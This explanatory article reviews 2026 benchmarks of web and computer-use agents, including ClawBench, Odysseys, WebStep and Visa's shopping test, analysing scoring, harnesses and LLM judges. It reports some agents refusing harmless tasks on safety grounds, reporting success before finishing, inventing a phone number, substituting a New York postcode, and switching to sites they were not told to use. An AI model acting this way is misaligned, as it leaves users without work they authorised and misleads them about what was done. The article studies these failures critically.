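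Models that score 97% or 98% on office files score about 35 points lower on WebArena-Pro, partly because a task counts as a success only if the run meets all its criteria. With partial credit, the average scores rise to 75.0% for Sol and 73.5% for Opus, which closes about a third of the gap. This kind of scoring can lower results even more on long tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of long desktop workflows, Steel.dev lists a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.7% with partial credit and 27.3% without it.

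The choice of tasks also lowers the score. Kerboua and colleagues had an agent try each candidate task and discarded the ones it solved on the first attempt. The benchmark therefore leaves out many easy tasks, and 62.3% is not an estimate of how often an agent will succeed at whatever a user asks for. The researchers also have a separate set of 100 easier tasks for development. In the same harness, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77% of those and 29.3% of the main 300.

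The harness made a large difference too. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.3% in a research harness that prompts the model for one action at a time, and 48.0% in OpenCode, a coding agent that can also run commands, edit files and start helper agents. All the leading scores came from coding agents of this kind, with Sol running in OpenAI's Codex and Opus in Anthropic's Claude Code. These agents worked mostly through browser tools, but their scores reflect the whole system, not just the model.

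The limit of 50 browser actions, by contrast, explains few of the failures. Only 8.0% of Codex's failed runs and 3.5% of Claude Code's reached it. If all of those runs had succeeded with a higher limit, Codex's score would have risen by about three points and Claude Code's by about one.

So some of the difficulty is real. Codex completed 67.2% of the tasks that stay within one application and 52.1% of those that span two or more. Claude Code completed 65.7% and 55.2%, respectively. Both systems did worse on tasks with audio or video. Opus solved only 48.8% of the 43 tasks that depend on a recording's contents, even with tools to transcribe speech and extract video frames.

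The failures were often mundane. Kimi gathered the details for a sales order from two applications and entered them in a third, but it ran out of actions before saving the order. The last screenshot shows it marked "Not Saved". Opus had to publish a page called "my summer vacation" but stopped after concluding that the page didn't exist, although the other coding agents found and published it. Sol created six files on its own machine and never finished adding them to the online drive, though it reported that one was missing.

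The verdicts probably include some false passes and some false failures. Programs decide the clear-cut criteria, but an LLM judge makes the final decision on many of the others. In a check, the judge agreed with human labels on 89.5% of individual criteria.

### Long tasks

Agents that click accurately still fail at tasks, and the usual explanation is that the tasks take many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$.

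| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would fail nearly half of its 30-step tasks. To complete 90% of them, it would need to get each step right about 99.65% of the time. Because errors compound across steps, a small improvement in a model can produce a sudden jump in its benchmark score.

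Results on long tasks seem to fit this pattern. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) combines related errands from the browsing histories of 248 people into long tasks on the live web. It also includes tasks the researchers wrote themselves and others drafted by a language model, for a total of 200, with instructions averaging 272 words. One task is to make a spreadsheet of exactly ten New York knee surgeons and leave each surgeon's profile page open in its own tab. An LLM judge checks about six criteria per task, and all must be met.

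In that study, from April 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 44.5% of the tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 33.5%. Opus completed 97.8% of the easy tasks, 71.7% of the medium ones and 11.0% of the hard ones. More than half of the tasks are hard, which lowers the overall figure. With equal numbers of tasks at each level, Opus would have scored about 60%.

But the failures seem to come from running out of steps or stopping early, rather than from one bad step. Opus reached the limit of 100 steps on 39% of tasks. In half of the runs where it scored zero, it kept researching and never produced the document the user wanted. When Jang and colleagues doubled the limit, it completed many more tasks, which would not have happened if an early mistake had already ruined them. In four of its seven runs with a score of zero, GPT-5.4 instead wrote a long, sensible plan and then stopped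 after a few steps, sometimes without touching the browser.

The scores on individual criteria support the same conclusion. Opus met 68.9% of them on average. If it had met each one independently with that probability, it would have completed only about 11% of tasks with six criteria. It actually completed four times that share, because it tends to meet all the criteria on tasks it can handle and miss several on tasks it can't.

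Agents can also repair their mistakes, which $p^n$ ignores. If an agent corrects a fraction $r$ of its wrong steps before they do any harm, the probability of completing the task becomes

$$\bigl[1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr]^n.$$

If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, its chance of completing a 30-step task is 55%, but this rises to 94% if it repairs nine in ten of its mistakes. Some of the repairs in Odysseys were resourceful. When a product page failed to display properly, GPT-5.4 sometimes found the sizes and stock levels in the page's source code. When a site refused access, Opus sometimes looked for an archived copy.

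Such repairs are only possible if the problem is visible and the agent can still go back. A wrong date in a booking form is easy to correct before the agent submits it, but much harder afterwards. A misread price may never produce an error message. The simple formula is therefore probably too pessimistic about browsing, but more accurate for the last steps of a purchase or booking. Odysseys offers little evidence on those steps, because Jang and colleagues designed its tasks to avoid purchases and form submissions. The models it tested are also several releases old.

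### Other languages, and a cookie notice

Most tests of web agents use English pages. Monjur and colleagues built each of their six websites in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic, with the same code and records, so differences in score come mainly from the language. The study is from October 2026, but it used small models at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
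|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | 84.9% | 82.7% | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | 78.7% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | 74.7% | 72.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b (open) | 64.2% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 49.1% | 30.9% |

The first three models in the table score nearly the same in English, but in Amharic the best of them scores more than ten points above the worst. In one English shopping task, the agent applied the price filter. In the matching Bengali task, it searched for the right product but skipped the filter and chose something over the user's price limit.

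The English scores are high for such small models, partly because the browser is simple. It shows the agent a numbered list of links and forms, and a single action fills in a whole form and submits it, so the agent doesn't have to open a calendar or click the right button. On tasks where the agent had to recognise a product, car or post from a picture, even Gemini scored only about 60% in English.

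Two ordinary interruptions lowered success rates far more than a change of language did. In a second round, the agents had to dismiss a cookie notice and then an advertisement for an app, with two extra steps allowed for this. Gemini's success rate fell from roughly 80% across the languages to below 20% in every one. GPT-6 Luna fell less and took the lead, while gpt-oss-20b lost about half of its successes.

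The test is harsh because the "Install the app" link comes first and clicking it ends the run in failure, whereas a person could go back. All the models also ran with little or no reasoning. The result is still evidence that Gemini's 86.4% does not reflect a general ability to use websites, since two extra clicks were enough to wipe out most of that score. The study does not show whether Opus 5.5 or Astra would fail in the same way at full effort.

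### Requests from shoppers and from blind users

Benchmark instructions usually contain everything the agent needs, but real requests often don't. In November 2026, the payments company Visa published an experiment that tested how agents handle missing information. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes how 22 agents tried to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance for simulated shoppers. Each shopper was another AI agent with a list of needs, only some of which it volunteered. A television might have to work with a child's games console, support Dolby Vision and come with a 30-day return window. A purchase succeeded if the product matched the shopper's needs, so the agent had to ask good questions first.

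The average success rate was about 57%. Agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder did best, at 82%, followed by a Claude agent at 76%. The best OpenAI agent that Roberts mentions came sixth with 64%. The five most expensive agents averaged 67%, and the five cheapest averaged 50%.

Visa's head of growth describes the experiment as a test of product discovery. An agent could handle every page without error and still fail because it never asked about returns. The low average is therefore consistent with the 98% on office files, where the instructions are complete.

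The samples are also small. The article reports 15 shopping trips per agent, but 15 pass-or-fail trips cannot produce a rate of 82%. All three quoted rates fit 45 trips, which would be 15 for each product. With 45 trips, an agent that scored 82% could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 69% to 91%, so the order of the top agents could easily change if the test were repeated.

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,258 commands that eight blind people gave an agent in their own lives over three weeks. They used it on their own Windows computers, most often in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. The study excluded web applications, so it is only indirect evidence about web agents, but few other studies record what people ask for when they depend on the answer.

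The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. Human annotators judged that it had fully carried out 52.5% of the commands and made some progress on another 34%. In those partial runs, it completed 68% of the necessary steps on average before going wrong. The researchers later repeated the commands with four other models, whose success rates ranged from 37.9% to 48.5%.

Commands with an obvious control, such as changing a font, usually worked. The agents did worse when they had to open another menu or dialog to find the control. When a user wanted a 15-by-15 table, the agent stopped at the largest size in Word's visible grid and never opened the dialog for larger tables. In another run, it reached the option to save a document as a PDF but didn't press the final "Save" button. It also wrongly told one user that Word had no setting for custom margins. A sighted user might catch that error at a glance, but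 a blind user would have to search the menus with a screen reader.

The 52.5% rate may overstate the agent's usefulness. Kodandaram and colleagues caution that it covers only the tasks participants chose to attempt. Some participants kept the agent away from banking and passwords, and some stopped giving it certain kinds of work after it had repeatedly failed.

This figure doesn't apply to current models. GPT-5 is far behind Opus 5.5 and Astra, which make almost no mistakes in the web versions of some of the same programs. The two studies differ in other ways, including the wording of the requests, but newer models probably account for much of the gap.

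Here are the six tests together:

| Study | Date (2026) | Best result | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | December | 98%, Astra, Terra and Opus 5.5 | Partial credit for items in the saved file |
| Kerboua and colleagues | November | 62.3%, Sol and Opus 5.5 | Every criterion, checked by programs and an LLM judge |
| Visa, in Roberts | November | 82%, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder | A purchase that meets the shopper's needs |
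| Monjur and colleagues | October | 86.4% in English, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Correct answer or state of the site |
| Kodandaram and colleagues | September | 52.5%, GPT-5 | Full completion, judged by people |
| Jang and colleagues | April | 44.5%, Opus 4.6 | Every criterion, checked by an LLM judge |

Only the first three include the strongest models of late 2026, and only the first two of those are mainly about operating software. Their results differ because one measures careful editing in three familiar programs, while the other consists of tasks chosen because an agent had failed them.

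### One success in five, or five out of five

Everything so far concerns the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A user can ask again if a list of hotels is poor, but an agent that files the same expense form every week has to work every week.

If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Researchers call this pass@k. The chance that all $k$ attempts succeed is $p^k$, which they write as pass^k. For $p = 0.8$ and $k = 5$,

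$$1-(1-0.8)^5 \approx 0.9997 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

The same agent is thus almost certain to succeed at least once in five attempts but has only a one-in-three chance of succeeding in all five, and a developer could truthfully advertise either number.

Artificial Analysis argues that businesses need a correct answer every time, so it uses the stricter measure, success on every attempt, as the headline result of AA-AnalystAgent, a test of data analysis. In its *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answer questions about scientific images, with three attempts at each. Models that solve similar numbers of tasks at least once differ much more in how many they solve on all three attempts. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, solved 103 of 161 tasks on all three. Neither test involves a browser, but the distinction between succeeding once and succeeding every time also applies to web tasks.

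Both formulas can mislead when the tasks differ in difficulty. Compare two invented agents with the same average score:

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always solves 80% of tasks, never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Retries help the first agent but not the second. The second is still the better one to delegate to, because a user can learn which tasks to give it. Real agents fall somewhere in between. Whenever the chance of success varies from task to task, using the average success rate in the formulas overestimates how much retries help and underestimates how often an agent will succeed on every attempt at a task.

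In the office study, the models' errors were far from independent. Artificial Analysis reported repeat attempts for four models (Terra, Luna, Haiku 5.5 and the open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro) and found that between 29% and 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt. If a model got each item wrong at random 2% of the time, that share would be about 2% with two attempts and 0.04% with three. With a 10% error rate, it would be 10% and 1%.

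Even choosing the best of the models' attempts at each item would not have recovered those points. This is probably because a model that misreads a small, blurred 3 as an 8 will get much the same image next time and may well make the same mistake. Two matching results from one model are therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than they appear.

Retries also help only if somebody knows that the first attempt failed, a condition neither formula includes. When an agent reports a flawed spreadsheet as finished, the user has no reason to run the task again.

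## Why do agents struggle to complete transactions on live websites?

In April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of eight models, completed 33.3% of ClawBench's 153 everyday tasks on live websites, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. In some failures, the model made a mistake, such as ordering the wrong item. In others, the site blocked automated browsers, the harness was a poor fit for the model, or the run ended too early. The ClawBench team later published results from a different harness, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 56.9%. The first scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a model fills in forms, but the failures show how many things can stop an agent from completing a transaction.

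### Reading tasks and writing tasks in 2025

Agents already did worse on transactions than on lookups in 2025. Skyvern's *Web Bench*, from that year, has 5,750 tasks on 452 of the world's thousand most visited websites. It separates "read" tasks, in which the agent finds information, from "write" tasks, in which it fills in forms, logs in, enters security codes or downloads files. People checked the result of every run. Agents scored roughly as they had on WebVoyager on the read tasks, but all did much worse on the write tasks.

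Two faults were especially common in the write tasks. Agents often couldn't find the right control, such as the one that closes a pop-up. They also reported success too early. An agent would click "Submit" and assume the task was complete, even though the site had responded with a CAPTCHA.

Skyvern sells a web agent and built the benchmark with Halluminate, the company that later graded Yutori's agent. Skyvern's own agent came first on the write tasks, and most of the others ran on Skyvern's browser infrastructure, so the benchmark's ranking of the products deserves some suspicion. The gap between read and write tasks is more believable because every agent showed it, including Skyvern's. But the write tasks also cover logins and security codes, so part of the gap comes from trouble getting into a site. The models tested are also very old now, and the best overall was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

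### How ClawBench tests a purchase without buying anything

ClawBench, from April 2026, consists almost entirely of write tasks. The agent acts for an invented customer in Toronto and can look up the customer's address, CV, email account and payment card. The email account works, but the card does not. The prompt gives the agent full authority to log in, buy things and send applications, and instructs it not to ask for confirmation. The agent has 30 minutes per task.

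The browser extension that blocks the terminal request has to distinguish it from the many other requests a browser sends. Across all the runs, Zhang and colleagues counted 177,687 other requests of the types that can change something on a server. Nearly 99% of them were advertising, tracking or technical traffic. Another 464 contained words such as "checkout" or "payment", but the researchers inspected these and found none that would have placed an order. According to the project's documentation, also by Zhang and colleagues, when the extension finds a match, it ends the run by shutting down the agent and stopping the recording.

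An LLM judge then decides whether the run passed, using the five-layer recording of the agent, a recording of a person doing the same task, and the blocked request if there is one. The agent can take different steps from the person as long as it reaches an equivalent result. For an Uber Eats order of one Pad Thai with the note "no peanuts", the judge checks that the agent reached the final checkout step, that the basket holds exactly one Pad Thai, that the address is the customer's home, and that the note is included.

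### The April scores

All eight models used the same harness, OpenClaw. It gave them seven basic actions: open an address, click, type, scroll, read the page, take a screenshot and wait.

| Model | Success rate | Median tool calls per run | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 60 | $1.55 |
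| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 63 | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 | $0.11 |

All eight models failed the same 68 tasks, and there was no task that all eight solved. A person needed a median of about four and a half minutes per task, while Sonnet took nearly ten. Sonnet completed 10 of 16 shopping tasks but none of the 8 job-search tasks. Each model attempted each task once, so chance alone could move Sonnet's score by seven or eight points and may explain part of its lead over Qwen.

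Here GPT-5.4 scored below Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, even though OpenAI reported a score of 92.8% for GPT-5.4 on Online-Mind2Web. The middle column of the table shows that GPT-5.4 made no more than four tool calls in half of its runs, which explains most of its low score. Zhang and colleagues also report that its median number of outgoing web requests was zero, so the browser apparently never loaded a page in at least 77 of the 153 runs. Those runs provide no evidence of how well GPT-5.4 handles a checkout form.

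The paper does not establish why GPT-5.4 stopped early in those 77 runs. It might have refused, judged the task impossible or failed to work with OpenClaw's tools. Early exits do not fully explain its failures, because it passed only ten of the other runs, or about 13%.

### What went wrong in Sonnet's runs

Zhang and colleagues read through 38 of Sonnet's runs, including 26 failures, and tagged each with one or more causes:

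| Cause | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bot wall | 8 | A check for automated browsers stopped the agent on Zotero |
| Stopped before submitting | 7 | The agent left a car listing on AutoTrader half finished |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 | The agent logged in to Instacart and went no further |
| Wrong version of the product | 4 | One box of 20 McNuggets instead of two boxes of ten |
| Endless loop on a changing page | 3 | More than 1,200 actions on Airbnb before time ran out |
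| Invented information | 2 | A made-up phone number on a Make-A-Wish form |

Only some of these causes are the model's mistakes. The wrong product and the invented phone number clearly are, and a user would most want to know about those. On Airbnb, the model looped because it didn't notice that nothing was changing. But a bot wall would also have stopped a model that was much better at filling in forms.

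The Make-A-Wish run appears in this table of failures, but according to another part of the paper, the judge passed it. The phone number the agent entered was not in the customer's file, so the charity would have received a form with a number that belonged to a stranger or was out of service.

The cleanest comparison between models comes from Doodle, a scheduling site that all of them could access. The task was to create a meeting poll with four one-hour options and invite four people. Qwen 3.5 began clicking through the calendar week by week, estimated that this would take too long, switched to the month view and finished in about four and a half minutes. GPT-5.4 could not select times in the weekly grid and stopped after trying about a dozen ways of operating it by script. Gemini 3 Flash wrote an invalid command, received an error and sent nearly the same command again. It did this for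 125 of its 163 turns, each time adding the word "Inner" to the name of the control it was trying to click, until time ran out.

All three agents understood the task, but two failed on an ordinary calendar. Qwen succeeded because it changed its approach when progress was slow. These runs are much better evidence about competence than a run that ended at a bot wall.

Qwen's best performance produced quotes that the customer could not have used. On Insurify, which compares car insurance in the United States, it worked through about forty screens and reached a page of quotes. But the site had rejected the customer's Toronto postcode early on, so Qwen had entered one from New York, and the quotes were for a driver who lives there. The judge passed the run, and the paper presents it as a good example of how to handle a long form. The agent would have served the customer better by explaining that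 the site doesn't cover Canada.

### Sites that keep agents out

Many commercial websites try to detect automated browsers and then show a CAPTCHA or refuse access. They do this to stop ticket touts, spammers and mass copying, but an agent doing a legitimate task looks much like the bots they want to block. Agents also type and move around a page differently from people, which makes them easier to detect.

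ClawBench requires agents to attempt CAPTCHAs and counts a run as a failure if the agent can't get past one. In one run, GLM-5 had to apply for a flat through Zillow and met a human-verification check as soon as it opened the site. It correctly identified the check, kept trying for dozens of turns, then went to a different rental site, typed a search and stopped. In an Overleaf run, Sonnet spent much of its time on the CAPTCHA instead of the document it had to create.

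Agents repeatedly switched away from the site they were told to use. Some went to DoorDash or SkipTheDishes instead of Uber Eats, and one that had to submit a rental application on Zillow messaged a landlord through another site. The extension blocks only the request it expects on the original site, so that message may have been sent. Switching would also frustrate a user who had chosen a platform because of a voucher or a saved address.

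Bot walls affected eight of the 26 failures that the researchers sampled. If the same proportion held for all 102 of Sonnet's failures, about 31 involved a bot wall, and excluding those runs would raise its score from 33% to about 42%. Also excluding the runs that got stuck at login would raise it to about 50%. The sample is too small for precise figures, but a large part of Sonnet's failures evidently happened before it reached the form it had to complete.

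The browser's setup affects this too. Skyvern ran its agent on its own browser service and on another company's, and found that the agent could open more sites on Skyvern's. ClawBench starts every run with an empty browser profile and a new email address, so the agent often has to create an account first. An agent working in the user's own browser, with the user already logged in, would probably meet fewer of these checks.

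Refusals have a similar effect on the scores. Zhang and colleagues report that some models declined harmless tasks on safety grounds, though they don't say how many. A refusal leaves the task undone, but the user finds out straight away, which may not happen when an agent fills in a form wrongly.

### Two unfinished orders

The paper gives two of Sonnet's runs as examples of failures in which the agent got into the site but still didn't complete the purchase.

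In the first run, Sonnet had to buy one cleanser and one serum from a particular collection at Soko Glam, a Korean skincare shop. It put a $21 cleanser and a $25 serum in the basket, opened the checkout page and entered the email address and name. It had typed "664 Spadin", the start of the street address, when the recording ended. It never clicked the button to continue, so the judge failed the run.

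The test itself probably stopped Sonnet in the middle of a word, although Zhang and colleagues describe this as a failure to commit, in which the agent prepared everything correctly and then did not place the order. The shop's checkout software had sent a preliminary request with the address, city and phone number still empty. The extension, which stops the agent whenever it finds a match, had mistaken this request for the final order. The harness's time limits don't explain the stop, because the run lasted only 173 seconds and the harness ends a run after five minutes without any action or 30 minutes in total.

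The researchers had checked the extension on recordings of people doing the tasks, where it blocked nothing by mistake. That check could not rule out a mistake during an agent's run, because the page might send its requests at different times. The researchers recognise that the match was a false alarm and use it to argue that a test needs a judge as well as an extension, but they do not consider that it may have caused the failure.

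In the DoorDash run, Sonnet had to order a Big Mac and McNuggets with the fastest delivery. It found the restaurant, switched to the lunch and dinner menu, and added a Big Mac and then a box of 20 McNuggets with the three sauces the site required. After 110 turns, it said that both items were correct. It reached the checkout page 18 turns later but never chose a delivery speed or placed the order. The browser sent a request that the researchers treat as the attempt to order, but the request lacked the number identifying the basket.

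The paper calls this a "false completion". The evidence for that is weak, because Sonnet's remark was about the contents of the basket and Sonnet kept working afterwards. The case study includes no message telling the user that the food is on its way. The request is also doubtful evidence, because its name, "dropoffOptions", sounds more like a question about how to deliver the food than an order for it.

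The paper is also inconsistent about the instruction. In the case study, the customer wanted one box of 20 McNuggets, which would make Sonnet's choice correct, but in the table of failures the customer wanted two boxes of ten. The run fails under both versions because Sonnet ordered nothing, but the paper does not settle the details needed to count it as a wrong order or a false report of success.

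### Stopping before the final click

The Soko Glam run is one of seven that Zhang and colleagues describe as near misses, where the agent did everything except submit. They conclude that agents hesitate before the last click, because six of the eight models had many runs that reached the confirmation step but never sent the final request.

Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In the paper, final clicks and entries make up a smaller share of the actions in failed runs than in successful ones. But a run without a final click usually fails, so we would see this difference whatever made the agent stop. The label "near miss" is also generous, since Sonnet was still entering the address at Soko Glam and had completed only part of the listing on AutoTrader.

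If the agent could have placed the order and didn't, it failed, because the prompt had explicitly authorised the purchase and told it not to ask again. A user would have good reason to be annoyed that the groceries were left in the basket and never ordered.

Developers train agents to be careful about clicking the payment button. Meta's Muse asks the user before it buys something, and OpenAI's Dots let the user approve purchases. A model with that training may stop at the button even when a prompt tells it to go ahead, especially if it has been given a stranger's card and has nobody to consult. Stopping to ask would be the right behaviour in a consumer product, but ClawBench counts it as a failure because nobody is there to answer.

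Many other runs ended because the agent ran out of time or stopped acting. GLM-5 used up the full 30 minutes in nearly half of its runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stopped acting in 131 of 153 runs, and the harness shut it down after five idle minutes. An agent whose run ended this way at the last stage may have been slow or stuck rather than hesitant.

The agent's last message would often show why it did not submit. "Your basket is ready, shall I pay?" suggests caution, "I've placed your order" is a false claim of success, and a message that breaks off suggests an interrupted run. The recordings include these messages and the reason each run ended. The paper reports those reasons for each model as a whole, but does not separate out the runs that stopped at the final step. Until someone does that, the evidence shows that many agents did not submit, but not that they were reluctant to.

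### How far to trust the judge

The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also came first among the models it graded. To check its verdicts, Zhang and colleagues had people review all 153 runs by Sonnet and all 153 by GPT-5.4. They report that the judge and the reviewers agreed on 93.46% of Sonnet's runs and 84.97% of GPT-5.4's.

The published percentages work out to 51 Sonnet runs passed by the judge and 53 by the reviewers, with ten disagreements, so both must have passed the same 47 runs. Measured against the reviewers, the judge had 92% precision and 89% recall, and Cohen's kappa was about 0.85. If anything, the judge was slightly strict with its own model.

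For GPT-5.4, the judge passed ten runs and the reviewers passed 13, with 23 disagreements. If $a$ is the number of runs that both passed, the disagreements are the remaining passes on each side:

$$(10 - a) + (13 - a) = 23, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = 0.$$

The judge and the human reviewers did not agree on a single successful run. A judge that failed all 153 runs would have agreed with the reviewers 91.5% of the time. Kappa was about −0.08, which is slightly worse than chance, and a judge that passed ten runs at random would have had about a 40% chance of also having no successes in common with the reviewers.

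Such a complete mismatch suggests a clerical error, such as verdicts matched to the wrong runs. According to the paper, its appendix extends the audit to four models, but the cited section covers only the extension that blocks requests. For now, the overall rate for GPT-5.4 looks about right, at 6.5% against 8.5%, but the verdicts for individual runs can't be relied on.

This matters because many of the passes had no blocked request to confirm them. The success rates in the April table add up to about 215 passes, but according to the appendix, only 111 of the 1,224 runs triggered the extension. That leaves at least 104 passes, nearly half, unconfirmed. The number of unconfirmed passes is probably higher, because some runs triggered the extension and still failed, as at Soko Glam. The 111 runs came from only 35 tasks, whereas the models between them solved 85, so on at least 50 of the solved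 tasks the extension never blocked a request in any run.

The customer's card doesn't work, so many purchases could never produce a valid final order. For tasks behind such a payment step, according to the documentation by Zhang and colleagues, the extension looks for a pattern that cannot match anything. The agent has to enter the card and press the button. The payment fails, and the judge passes the run if everything before that was right. Similarly, on sites that ask for a phone number at sign-up, an agent that has completed all the earlier steps can pass without going further.

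These allowances are sensible, since an agent shouldn't fail for having a fake card, but they change what a pass means. In many of ClawBench's successes, a language model judged from the recording that the agent had done everything it could. No shop had accepted an order, and in about half the cases the test had not captured one either.

### The same models in another harness

The project's page has updated results from Zhang and colleagues, which include some of the April models running in a harness called Hermes. The tasks and grading instructions have not changed.

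| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 25.5% |

GPT-5.4's score nearly quadrupled, and Sonnet completed 36 more tasks. All three models improved by a wide margin, and the harness is the most obvious reason, though the websites may also have changed between the two sets of runs. The same page and Steel.dev's list of browser benchmarks still give 33.3%, or one task in three, as the best score to date, but these results supersede it.

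The project has also released a second version, with 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms. It closes the gap in the old rules. Zhang and colleagues explain that a run now passes only if it triggers the extension and a judge approves what the request contained. The judge applies a lenient standard, which passes a request unless something in it contradicts the instruction, and a strict one, which also fails a request if the judge cannot tell whether it follows the instruction.

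| Model (in Hermes) | Sent the expected request | Lenient pass | Strict pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 44.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 35.4% | 18.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.5% | 34.6% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 33.9% | 12.3% |

The columns separate failing to send the final request from sending one with the wrong details. Opus 4.7 sent the expected request in 71 of the 130 tasks and, for whatever reason, didn't get that far in the other 59. Of the 71 requests, 32 were clearly right, 13 contradicted the instruction and 26 were unclear. Getting to the end was a much bigger obstacle than entering the right details. The unclear cases probably arise because a final request may contain little more than a basket number, which doesn't show whether the basket held one Pad Thai or two.

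The scoring standard can affect a result as much as the choice of model. In early results from 11 May, Zhang and colleagues gave GLM-5.1 a score of 18.5%. Less than a month later, its score was 34.6% because the lenient standard had become the default. The share of requests sent was the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is also one of the models scored in the table, was the judge for all of these scores, and no human audit accompanies them.

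GLM-5.1 also ran in OpenClaw on the second version and passed none of the 130 tasks, though in Hermes it had reached the final request in almost half of them. A score of zero from a model this capable suggests that something in the setup was broken, which makes the low OpenClaw scores from April harder to trust.

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are several releases old. The published results for both versions of ClawBench stop in mid-2026 and include neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6 Astra. These newer models make almost no mistakes in office software, so they would very likely fill in ClawBench's forms more accurately. Whether they would complete many more of the orders also depends on how many of the shops block them.

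## Where in a form do agents go wrong?

Once an agent gets past the login page and the bot checks, each stage of filling in the form has its own typical errors. Some are obvious on the screen, but others still lead to a normal confirmation page, and the user finds out later from a bill or an unwanted email.

| Stage | Typical error | Would the user notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Misreading a number, or taking a switch for on when it is off | Rarely |
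| Choosing | Opening a similar-looking record | Rarely, because the confirmation looks normal |
| Choosing | Clicking next to the button | Only if they check that something changed |
| Entering | Typing into a control that ignores it, or filling in the wrong field | Often, if they look at the form |
| Reviewing | Dropping a condition, or leaving an unwanted extra selected | Rarely before the bill arrives |
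| Submitting | Leaving without saving, or missing an error message | Rarely, if the agent reports success |
| Recovering | Repeating an action that changes nothing | Usually, because the run never finishes |

### Tracing a failure to a step

Most tests check only how a run ended, so an agent that finds the right colleague's message but adds the wrong emoji gets the same score as one that never finds the message. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebStep, a benchmark of 1,800 tasks, such as booking the cheapest cabin with a pool. Its ten simulated websites record what the agent does at every step.

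Each site runs on a formal model of everything that matters to the tasks. The model's state is $s = (s^p, s^i)$, where $s^p$ is the agent's position in the interface, including any filters and open windows, and $s^i$ is the set of item details the site has revealed. When the agent clicks or types, the model computes the next state, $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$, and the site redraws the page from it. A click on the search box, a dozen keystrokes and a click on the search button count as one action, "search". This produces an exact record of the agent's steps, so nobody has to label them by hand or use an LLM judge.

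For every task, the software also works out a correct path to compare with the agent's. An agent can leave that path without making a mistake. In one email task, the path takes seven actions because it opens three similar messages to check them. A small model called UI-TARS instead searched for the code word in the message and finished in three actions. Chung and colleagues find the real errors by comparing a successful and a failed run of the same task and looking for the last state both reached.

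They also measure how often an agent found the right item, and how often it then completed the task:

| Model | Found the right item | Completed the task after finding it | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 93.7% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 92.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 66.3% | 86.7% | 58.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Fara-7B | 47.3% | 75.0% | 35.7% |
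| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.3% | 78.6% | 34.4% |

Agents failed more often by choosing the wrong item than by getting the final action wrong. Choosing the wrong item accounts for about three fifths of Claude's failures and four fifths of Fara's. Claude also received a list of the page's elements, while the others worked only from screenshots, so its small lead over GPT-5.4 may come from that extra information rather than from the model.

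*WebSP-Eval*, by Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, tests agents on the privacy and security settings of 28 live websites, which are closer to an ordinary form. Its 200 test cases involve switches, checkboxes and radio buttons, often with a Save button further down the page. In one version, the prompt includes directions, such as going to the account settings and then to privacy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best of eight models, completed 84.5% of the cases with directions and 82.5% without. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.5% and 53%, so finding the right page was a much bigger problem for the weaker model. Three LLMs judged the runs by majority vote and agreed with human labels on 95.5% of a sample. They used the agent's log of its thoughts and actions, the screenshots and a list of correct steps, but had no record of what the websites had stored.

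### Reading the page

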